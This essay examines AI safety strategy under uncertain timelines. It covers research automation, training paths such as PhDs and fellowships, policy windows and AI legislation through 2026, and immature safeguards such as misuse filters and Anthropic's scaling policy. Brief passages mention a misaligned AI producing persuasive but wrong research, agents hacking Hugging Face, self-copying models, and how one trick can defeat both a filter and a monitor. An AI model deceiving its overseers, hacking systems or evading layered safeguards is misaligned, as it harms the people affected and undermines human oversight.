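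Much of agent foundations is the less precise kind of research. Demski thinks confusion about basic concepts such as human values holds back progress in AI safety, and Gillen's team wants a new theory of minds. No test can show that such confusion is gone, so it is hard to train an AI system to clear it up or to tell whether the system has succeeded. AI might still help by finding counterexamples or checking proofs, and Demski is interested in using it to speed up safety research.

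The slowest stages of a serial programme limit how fast it can go. Suppose four of the director's remaining seven years are well-specified work, and the other three are for deciding what to study and making sense of the results. If AI does the well-specified work ten times as fast, the programme takes 3.4 years, and even at a hundred times as fast it takes just over three. Training successors and gaining officials' trust may also take years, however fast the research goes.

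The AI systems that speed up the research also speed up AI development, so faster research doesn't guarantee that the programme finishes in time. If AI doubles the pace of both, the seven-year programme takes three and a half years, but advanced AI that was seven years away also arrives in three and a half. Automation improves the director's chances only if it speeds up her kind of research more than it speeds up AI development. At present, it seems more likely to speed up AI development more than conceptual work, since much of AI development consists of engineering tasks with measurable results.

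Researchers can check a formal proof without trusting its author, but they can't check a new account of human values in the same way, and a misaligned AI system might produce one that was persuasive but wrong. Demski's main research question is when one intelligence can trust another that is at least as clever. Relying on an AI system's answer to that question would require some of the trust that the research is meant to justify.

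The period in which AI can do useful safety research but isn't yet transformative may also be short. The open letter on behalf of MIRI's team argued that to use it well, people will need questions ready and enough knowledge to judge the answers. If the director expects such a period, she could postpone experiments that AI is likely to do cheaply later, unless the next stage depends on them. She would have more reason to keep the few researchers who decide what to ask, since they cost much less than the whole programme and would take years to replace.

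## Training researchers when the deadline is unknown

Researchers who can decide which problems to study take years to train, so they can't be replaced quickly. The main routes into AI safety are a doctorate, a research fellowship of a few months, and a move from another career. How much an unknown deadline matters to a newcomer depends on which route they choose.

### How long each route takes

A doctorate is the slowest training route. People who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. Their median age on finishing was almost 31. Applicants also wait most of a year between applying and starting, as *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024)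 points out.

Fellowships take months to complete. MATS, one of the largest, matches fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and over 80% of fellows then get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have participated since late 2021, up from the 446 that MATS reported in January 2026. MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship open to people with no previous experience.

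In theory, a mid-career move can be even quicker. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. Getting hired can take much longer. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

### What the deadline does to each route

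Suppose transformative AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. Someone starting a five-year doctorate then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finishing before it arrives, compared with 95% for someone starting six months of training. If the annual chance is 30%, these figures fall to 17% and 84%. Ord's 20% chance over five years is equivalent to only about 4% a year, while a 30% annual chance makes arrival within two years slightly more likely than not.

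If mid-career recruits spend eight months applying for jobs, 7% of them would be too late at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. Almost all of that loss comes from hiring, since the training takes only days.

A researcher also needs time to use what she has learned. If transformative AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, someone who has just finished training can expect another 9.5 years before it arrives, or 2.8 years if the chance is 30%. Multiplying this figure by the chance of finishing training before transformative AI arrives gives the expected years of work after each kind of training.

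But doctoral students and fellows both do research while they train. Over 80% of fellows in one earlier Anthropic cohort produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The last row of the table assumes that a year of training on either route is worth half a year of a fellowship graduate's later work.

| | 10% chance a year | 30% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
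| Finish a five-year doctorate in time | 59% | 17% |
| Finish six months of training in time | 95% | 84% |
| Expected years of work after a doctorate | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected years of work after six months of training | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| How much better a doctorate must make each later year, if training produces nothing | 1.6 times | 5.0 times |
| The same, if training time counts for half | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |

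If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a doctorate is worth the delay if it makes someone's later work at least 30% more valuable. If the chance is 30% a year, the doctorate has to triple the value of that work. The true thresholds are probably a little higher, because someone who skips the doctorate also improves over five years in a job.

### Does the choice of a PhD depend on timelines?

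Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, drew on his work as a careers adviser. His argument has six steps:

1. A median forecast is not a deadline. The one he used had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence, but it left a 41% chance of arrival more than six years after he wrote.
2. Delay therefore costs less than people think. After the discount for late payoff, a career delayed by six years would keep about 45% of its value, so the delay would be worth it if it made someone slightly more than twice as effective.
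3. Such forecasts are unreliable, so the true uncertainty is wider still.
4. A doctorate isn't simply a delay. It is more like a junior research job, although American students may spend the first year or two partly in classes.
5. Someone who skips the doctorate doesn't enter the same career six years earlier. She enters a different one, and often spends the first couple of years learning the basics of that.
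6. Supervisors, research groups and students vary so much that personal fit can change the value of a doctorate far more than timelines do.

The second step doesn't support his conclusion much. On Ord's figures, a six-year delay would need to make a person only about 1.3 times as effective to be worthwhile. If the same delay has to more than double her effectiveness, timelines matter a good deal. His case rests mainly on the last three steps, which are fairly convincing for an individual student.

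Lawsen also named exceptions, where a doctorate looks worse. If timelines are very short, today's methods probably lead directly to advanced AI, and the most advanced models are harder to work on at a university than in a company. A doctorate also looks worse if its only purpose is to build skills and it involves no research relevant to AI safety. Many jobs don't require a doctorate, so starting one without checking whether the intended job does is a mistake on any timeline.

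A PhD student who began in autumn 2023 and took the American median time would finish in mid-2029. If the automation of AI research comes in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, her thesis will be too late to affect it, though she will have had about four years to publish other work.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, objects that a PhD locks people in for three to seven years. It adds that academics often don't know which problems are urgent inside AI companies, and that most of their papers have no practical effect. The author still sees good reasons to do a PhD, such as the freedom to test one's own ideas, or a lack of better offers. A reader replied that a PhD is the easiest source of funding for anyone without a doctorate who wants to do research.

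*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that students aren't locked in, because they can leave when something better comes up, though it concedes that leaving may upset a supervisor and harm the wider AI safety community. The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Students are free to quit, but quitting feels like failure, and the first essay's author thinks many people who ought to quit never do. That author did quit, having decided before starting to reconsider later and leave if the doctorate was no longer right. A student who sets a review after two years risks about two years of her career instead of six.

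The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave recommends doctorates for training research leads, but not for most jobs in the field. He thinks the field is short of research leads, who come up with new research programmes, judge which ideas are worth pursuing and eventually supervise others. Testing an idea may take six months, but a good supervisor can often see within a week that it won't work, so a student with a supervisor learns from many more ideas than someone working alone. Research engineers in companies get better at carrying out projects, but they mostly work on other people's.

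Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and he accepts that this is unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five. With ten years left, a new lead would still have about five years to contribute. One reader objected that "within ten years" might mean next year. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every world, and that if a doctorate made someone's research three times as good, doing research for half as long could still be the better choice. Three times is also the threshold in the table at a 30% yearly chance. But nobody has measured how much a doctorate improves research, and Gleave says universities may be selecting people who would have become good researchers anyway.

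Automation strengthens his argument. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. If so, the field will most need the skills that take longest to teach, and a student who starts learning them now may still finish too late.

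### The missing cohort

An organisation that expects short timelines can save money immediately by cutting student outreach and doctoral places, but the harm takes years to show. Suppose the field admits 50 doctoral students a year, each of whom takes six years to graduate, and funders pay for no new places in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Fifty people still graduate every year through 2032, but nobody graduates from 2033 to 2035. Cuts to undergraduate outreach take even longer to show.

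If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the field loses only the research that the 150 missing graduates would have done as students. If it arrives in 2042, the field lacks those graduates for most of a decade, including the years when some of them would have supervised others.

More funding can't fill the gap quickly. A funder who notices it in 2033 and doubles the number of training places will see the first extra graduates in 2039, provided there are enough supervisors. Funders would get an earlier warning by tracking how many students are in each year of training, because the number of working researchers doesn't fall until it is too late to prevent a shortage.

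A pause in training causes a greater loss when the field is growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. The total in 2022 was 400, so the field grew by roughly 40% a year. If newcomers help recruit and train the next ones, a one-year pause leaves the field about 29% smaller than it would have been, for as long as growth continues at that rate.

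Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere could replace some of the missing cohort. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends approaching people with strong records directly instead of waiting for applications, then offering them a short workshop, a grant to cover the move and help finding colleagues. Its model is Praxis, an event where invited champion debaters did some preparatory reading and then attended two days of talks. According to the proposal, fellowships put off mid-career people because they would have to leave a secure job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no promise of work afterwards.

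One reader doubted that so little preparation would be enough, except perhaps for operations staff, and thought a difficult route helps select committed people. Another reason for caution is that the proposal mainly targets communications, operations and management. A manager with fifteen years' experience can do a great deal for a research organisation, but she can't replace someone who has spent six years learning which questions about AI are worth asking.

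Government work is different because much of what it requires comes from experience inside institutions. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know how policy is made and can't learn it from reading alone. Former officials already know how it is made, but one person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. If timelines are short, this prejudice could keep out some of the people who could contribute soonest.

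### More juniors than supervisors

Preparing for a short deadline can also produce too many trainees. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in 2025. Many will want jobs in organisations that have nobody to supervise them.

Interviewees told MATS that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who can already work independently, and three months is often too short to identify them. Employers also expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI does more of it. Someone can finish a fellowship quickly and still wait a long time for useful work.

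Supervision seems less scarce during the fellowship. MATS (2026) describes a summer cohort with about 120 offers, 100 mentors and 2,200 applicants. But guiding one fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years.

So far, most MATS fellows seem to find a place in the field. In September, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni were in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from about 80% in January. The drop may only mean that the newest fellows have had less time to find work. Neither figure shows how many would have entered the field without MATS, which is a serious gap in the evidence when a programme can be so selective. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS admits that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". It is hiring someone to work out, among other things, what an additional fellow or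 mentor is worth. Meanwhile, MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) describes plans to double its staff within a year and grow very rapidly for several more.

If timelines turn out long and juniors can find work in the meantime, some of this surplus will correct itself, because those who stay will become the supervisors the field now lacks.

### Student, supervisor and funder

One reader told Lawsen that shorter timelines should mean fewer doctorates and a higher bar for personal fit. Lawsen replied that deciding centrally what share of people should take each path is usually a poor way to allocate talent. His advice suits a student, who has one career and may be three times as productive under one supervisor as under another. A funder paying for a hundred places can't rely on personal fit in the same way, because the differences between students largely average out, while an early arrival of transformative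 AI would affect all hundred at once. Timelines should therefore influence the funder's decision more than the student's.

The student can also apply first and decide later. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, plus fees of around $80 per university. If she applies in December 2026, she doesn't have to decide until about September 2027, and she can look for a job or do a fellowship in the meantime. She can also combine the routes, as Johannes Treutlein did. He completed a MATS fellowship in 2022, started a doctorate at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

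If the director takes on a doctoral student and closes the programme three years later, the student may lose her supervisor and her topic. The director can reduce that risk by choosing projects that produce something useful within two years and by finding a second supervisor at the start. Because her own time for supervision is limited, she also has to choose between a new student and an experienced recruit who could contribute within months. The recruit is the better choice if timelines are short, but if they are long, the student might be supervising others by the late 2030s.

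A funder who thinks short timelines have become more likely can move some money from new doctorates to mid-career grants and senior researchers' supervision time, while still funding some new doctorates. She could also fund doctorates in stages, with a review after two years. Cutting new doctoral places to zero would be hard to justify if she shares the director's estimates, because she would give up a whole cohort that she thinks has an 80% chance of being needed.

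## Policy windows and the cost of arriving late

The main argument for switching early in AI governance is that a campaign may miss its chance to pass a law and not get another before transformative AI arrives. By contrast, a funder who wrongly cuts doctoral places can restore them, although the next graduates will come years late.

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who wanted to know why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. In a 1984 book based on interviews in Washington, he described three processes that run largely independently of each other:

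- **Problems.** A disaster or a striking statistic convinces officials that something needs fixing.
- **Proposals.** Specialists draft and revise solutions, often for years before anyone in power wants one.
- **Politics.** Elections, the public mood and changes of personnel determine what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes action possible. A law can pass if somebody brings together the problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions in time. Leaders in a hurry choose from proposals that already exist, so advocates who start drafting only once the window is open usually finish too late, and someone else's proposal gets the attention.

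Congress's debate about chip exports in late 2026 followed this pattern. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links to China broke at the end of October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how, within weeks, lawmakers were trying to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill. They took much of the wording from bills that predated the scandal.

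Policy windows close when the event that opened them drops out of the news, when the people in office change, or when leaders feel they have dealt with the problem. Many open again. Congress passes a defence bill every year and voters elect a new House every two, so missing one of these chances means waiting a year or two for the next. A window has closed for good only when a law could no longer achieve its purpose. For example, rules for releasing a model safely don't help once its developer has let anyone download it. Similarly, if transformative AI arrives in 2029, a window that reopens in 2031 has in effect closed for good.

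The argument that late pivots mainly cost policy windows has four premises:

1. Windows are few.
2. They close, and may not reopen in time.
3. Preparing for one takes years.
4. Early rules shape later ones.

If all four hold, someone who switches late will either miss the policy window or reach it without a proposal and have to accept rules written by others.

### How often windows have opened

ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened the first big policy window for AI safety. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither the letter nor the statement came with a draft law. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged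 in a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

| Opening | Proposals available | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public statements | A six-month pause; government testing of models | Bletchley declaration; British and American testing institutes; a US executive order that Trump revoked in 2025 |
| 2024: California's legislative session | SB 1047 | Passed by legislators, vetoed by the governor |
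| 2025: California's next session | SB 53 | Law; New York and Illinois have since passed their own |
| Spring 2026: the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model | A federal bill by Representative Jay Obernolte | A draft with support from both parties |
| July 2026: OpenAI's agents hack the company Hugging Face | The FRONTIER Act; a "kill switch" bill | Both introduced, neither passed |
| September 2026: a resignation at Anthropic and calls to slow down | Outside evaluators inside companies; a ban on superintelligence | A voluntary accord; the ban introduced |
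| November 2026: midterm elections | A revised FRONTIER Act; the ban | Undecided |

Seven policy windows in four years is more than the first premise implies, and four of them opened in 2026. But most led to no binding rules, so windows in which a law passes are much rarer.

The second premise looked right in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had one week left before a recess that would last until after the elections. President Trump had said the claim that AI would take over was a "hoax", and the Speaker said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

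Seven weeks later the Democrats won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than laws against AI takeover. The political obstacle also remains, because the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four fewer than they need to end debate on most bills and 11 fewer than they need to override a veto from Trump.

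So far, policy windows have closed and reopened within months. They reopened partly because AI kept improving and causing incidents, which will probably continue while progress is fast. But fast progress also leaves less time for a law to help, so this pattern should give little comfort to people who expect short timelines.

### Two texts that were ready

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready but the politics was not. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, and theirs was the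 report that compared AI with tobacco.

Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits. The veto therefore delayed California's law by a year and left it without some of the strongest measures. California would probably have lost more if Wiener hadn't had a bill to put the recommendations into.

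Even audits returned to the policy agenda in mid-September 2026 when, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

The other text came from Obernolte, a California Republican, who spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that she gave the Mythos announcement as a reason. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it combined safety testing and independent audits with a three-year override of state rules on AI development.

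The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, became public on 16 July. One week later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The two could move this fast because they had already settled most of their disagreements.

But having a text ready didn't get them a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". In September he was still hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps to go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues say her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits for cases where AI systems help build their successors.

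If Congress had rushed the July text through after the attack, federal rules would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. People who think states should be free to go further will have gained from the delay if Trahan's version passes. Missing a policy window does harm only if what would have passed then was better than what comes later.

### How long preparation takes

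The third premise is right about only some kinds of preparation. Legislators can draft bills quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill, which would require companies to be able to shut down advanced systems, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Another pair announced a bill on AI agents within two months of the attack. Obernolte took longer to find allies than either pair took to produce a bill, and building an agency that can enforce the rules takes longer still.

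An existing text may also need changes to suit the window that opens. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for slowing AI development, on 9 July, two days before the attack began. In that plan, countries reach an international agreement before the United States passes serious laws of its own. By 5 August the group had produced tentative proposals for American regulation, and its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting in the United States might be better. The change took four weeks, much less time than writing a plan from scratch would have taken. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, though no law has resulted yet.

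### Whether early rules last

Some early rules have served as models. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal regulation, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would give developers 15 days to report serious incidents and cover companies with over $500 million in AI revenue. California's SB 53 has the same reporting deadline and also sets a $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so the similarity reflects the company's consistency as much as California's influence.

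Other early rules didn't last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A new president can revoke an order alone, but repealing a statute takes a majority in Congress. Advocates who settle for an order because the policy window is short may therefore have to win the same argument again.

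Early rules can also prompt efforts to block or overturn them. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "too blunt" (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from governors and lawmakers in both parties.

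The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. State laws have changed the federal debate, since any federal bill now has to match them, override them or build on them, but they haven't determined the outcome.

### The price of an 18-month delay

Suppose a campaign group needs a year to prepare a bill and find allies. After that, windows for passing the bill open at random, on average once every six years. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a group that starts now has two years to catch a window and a 28% chance of passing the bill. If it starts 18 months later, it has six months and an 8% chance. If transformative AI is 15 years away, the same delay lowers its chance from 90% to 88%.

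| | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and campaign now | 28% | 90% |
| Prepare and campaign 18 months later | 8% | 88% |
| Prepare now, campaign 18 months later | 22% | 89% |

The bottom row is for a group that prepares its bill and allies now but keeps most of its people on other work for 18 months. If timelines are short, this avoids about two-thirds of the loss from a late start. Preparation also takes far fewer resources than a full pivot, and it lowers C_late, the cost of pivoting late. Under the switching threshold formula, a lower C_late lets the group wait for stronger evidence before committing everyone.

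These frequencies are invented. A prepared bill can go out of date. A bill drafted in 2023 around the amount of computing used to train a model would have needed changes by 2026. Allies lose elections or move to other committees. The group therefore has to keep revising the text and meeting new staff, which might take one or two people.

### Bills that assume short timelines

Moving early has its own costs. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, describes them from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI within a few years but worried about policy bets that make sense only if timelines are short. He listed four measures that he considered useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

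- independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems;
- government monitoring of how AI changes the economy;
- investment in chip factories and electricity generation;
- better security at the leading AI companies.

Investment in chips and electricity is the doubtful item on this list, because more computing power could also bring transformative AI sooner.

Clark then gave three examples of actions that people might regret if timelines turned out long. Extreme security could make companies' staff miserable, and they might later abandon it. Mandatory third-party testing before release would slow development and could provoke a backlash, and he thought the fight over SB 1047 had been a preview of this. People who dramatised a particular misuse could give somebody the idea, or lose the public's trust if the danger never appeared.

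Some readers took this as an excuse for inaction, but Clark also said the four safer measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. A policy group can't avoid the dilemma by supporting only what is useful on every timeline, because the measures that matter most on short timelines may be the ones it would regret on long ones.

A measure that looks premature when proposed can be overdue by the time it would have taken effect. In June 2026, 15 months after Clark's essay, Anthropic called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder, Amodei had thought the risks weren't clear enough for precise rules until Mythos changed his mind. SB 1047's audits would already have been in force when Mythos appeared.

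A bill based on short timelines can fail. In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the training of advanced models until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department could change every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Boston 25 News considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, and even if the next Congress passed it, it would need Trump's signature. A failed bill can still contribute to later legislation, as when the defeat of SB 1047 led to the report behind SB 53.

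Failure can also harden opponents. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) complains that state AI laws often rest on concerns about existential risk. He wants Congress to stop states from treating the smallest possibility of disaster as a reason for extreme precaution. Bills like SB 1047 gave critics this argument, but they don't fully explain the campaign against state laws. The proposed ten-year ban covered AI rules in dozens of states, and most of those rules had nothing to do with extinction.

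The worst outcome may be a law that locks in the wrong rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used it well. In Amodei's view, the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He runs a company that a pause would have held back, but it is fair to ask how the extra time would have been used. Governments could have used it partly to hire experts and set up agencies, which takes years however weak the models are.

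These proposals would also do very different amounts of harm if timelines turn out long. The Sanders–Casar pause might last years, because it ends only when a department that doesn't yet exist has finished its work. In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If that wait proved unnecessary, it would set progress back a few months per model. It would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of short timelines than the pause would, though it may also do far too little if they are short.

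### Work on companies or on governments

Timelines also affect whom to persuade. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a governance researcher compared strategies for artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2030 with strategies for a later arrival. If AGI came before 2030, he thought there was an 85% chance that an organisation already trying to build it would be the one to do so, and a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. For that case, he therefore favoured work on AI companies' internal rules, and outreach to senior researchers and to young people motivated enough to contribute within a few years. For a later arrival, he favoured general community building, an AI safety community in China and, with less confidence, work with national governments. He also thought short timelines justified riskier plans. One reader objected that the gains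 if AGI came early would not make up for the losses if it came late.

Four years later, his account needs some changes. He has been right about the companies so far, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind, his two favourites, are still among the leaders. But he thought public opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift as much as necessary, and AI was a major election issue in less than four. He advised against publicising the risk to the general public in case governments joined the race. That advice no longer serves a purpose, as he said would happen once governments understood AI's power. His forecast about national policy has held up better than his reasoning for it. The United States had no federal law on catastrophic AI risk by December 2026, even though the public was paying attention.

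Efforts to influence companies brought faster results in 2026, through a series of calls to slow down. At the end of July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international limits on how quickly AI becomes more capable. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who explained the letter's title by saying that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Its authors said they did not see the framework as a replacement for laws.

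Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies coordinate on the pace of AI, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei explained that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

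Two days later Trump mocked industry leaders for asking for regulation. Yet on 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord resembles parts of Amodei's plan, but the plan may not have caused it. The FRONTIER Act already included demands for outside audits, and the Hugging Face attack had put every company under pressure.

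Voluntary steps are quick partly because companies choose them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that racing makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. His worry follows from Kingdon's account. If a window is short and companies have the most detailed proposals, governments will be tempted to adopt those, and campaigners who arrive late will be arguing over details.

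By the end of November, Amodei himself was asking for more than voluntary steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and that only a ban would be enough.

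In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts it could be enforced. He says the companies that promised evaluators employee-level access are already giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets. He also can't see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

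## Putting unfinished safety techniques into use

A law like the one Amodei outlines works only if somebody knows how to assess the risks and what to test for, and researchers are still working out both for the most advanced models. So governments and companies that act now have to use unfinished techniques.

A safety technique is immature for a particular use if people don't yet know enough about when it fails to rely on it for that use. For example, a filter might read conversations with an AI model and block any that would help someone make a biological weapon. Its makers may know that it stops most amateurs but have little idea how well it would work against experts. The filter is then mature enough to use against amateurs, but immature as a defence against a government's weapons programme.

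Both timing errors lead people to use immature techniques. Someone who pivots too late has to use whatever techniques are available. A company that expects transformative AI in 18 months can't wait ten years for a proof that its models are safe, so it installs a filter without knowing whether that will be enough. Someone who pivots too early may commit to a method before anyone understands it. If a law requires today's filter and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2042, companies may spend years maintaining a safeguard designed for AI systems they no longer build.

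### One layer, the only layer, or the law

A company can use the filter as one safeguard among several. Anthropic's 2024 plans, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), described four layers: vetting users, filtering conversations as they happen, monitoring them afterwards, and quickly repairing any weakness found. If the filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the later monitoring misses 20%, only 2% get past both when the two fail for unrelated reasons, but up to 10% do when the same trick defeats both.

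Relying on the filter alone is riskier, because nothing catches what it misses. Writing it into a law or technical standard means every company has to use it, including those with something better, and correcting a mistake takes a new vote or another round of committee meetings.

An immature technique can be worse than nothing if people take more risks because they trust it. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks 60% of dangerous requests, and therefore offers its model to three times as many people. If dangerous requests also triple, the number that succeed rises by 20%.

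A rule can also outlast the assumptions behind it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for a sixfold margin between the models it tested and any that might be dangerous. A year later the company admitted that its methods couldn't predict that margin with confidence and dropped the number. If the number had been in a statute, a majority of legislators would have had to vote to remove it.

Following rules also takes time away from research. The same policy required tests every three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that this schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. One round of tests was three days late, partly because staff were improving it. The company has since extended the interval to six months.

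The AI safety field may have suffered a similar loss. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's policy, one critic guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into capability tests and the commitments built on them. Someone who hires for METR doubted that METR had drawn many people away from other safety work, since few of its staff had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. Another reader recognised about half the staff from years around the field. Nobody in the exchange had good figures, but it is fair to ask whether any popular technique is drawing people and funding away from other work.

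When a technique fails in public, people may lose faith in better ones too. Anthropic's promise to pause, a rule for when to stop building more powerful models, has damaged trust in this way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to act and copy themselves on their own. Each higher level required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place.

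Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before reaching level 3, a process it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It had firmly committed to safeguards that nobody could yet describe, and it warned that level 4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
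| October 2024 | 2.0 | Less frequent tests, and a general case for safety in place of fixed tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | End of the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | End of the general promise to pause; regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Smaller changes, including a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

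Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an earlier statement for the British government, Anthropic had called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Nine months after the 2025 version, the company replaced the commitment with narrower promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic doesn't.

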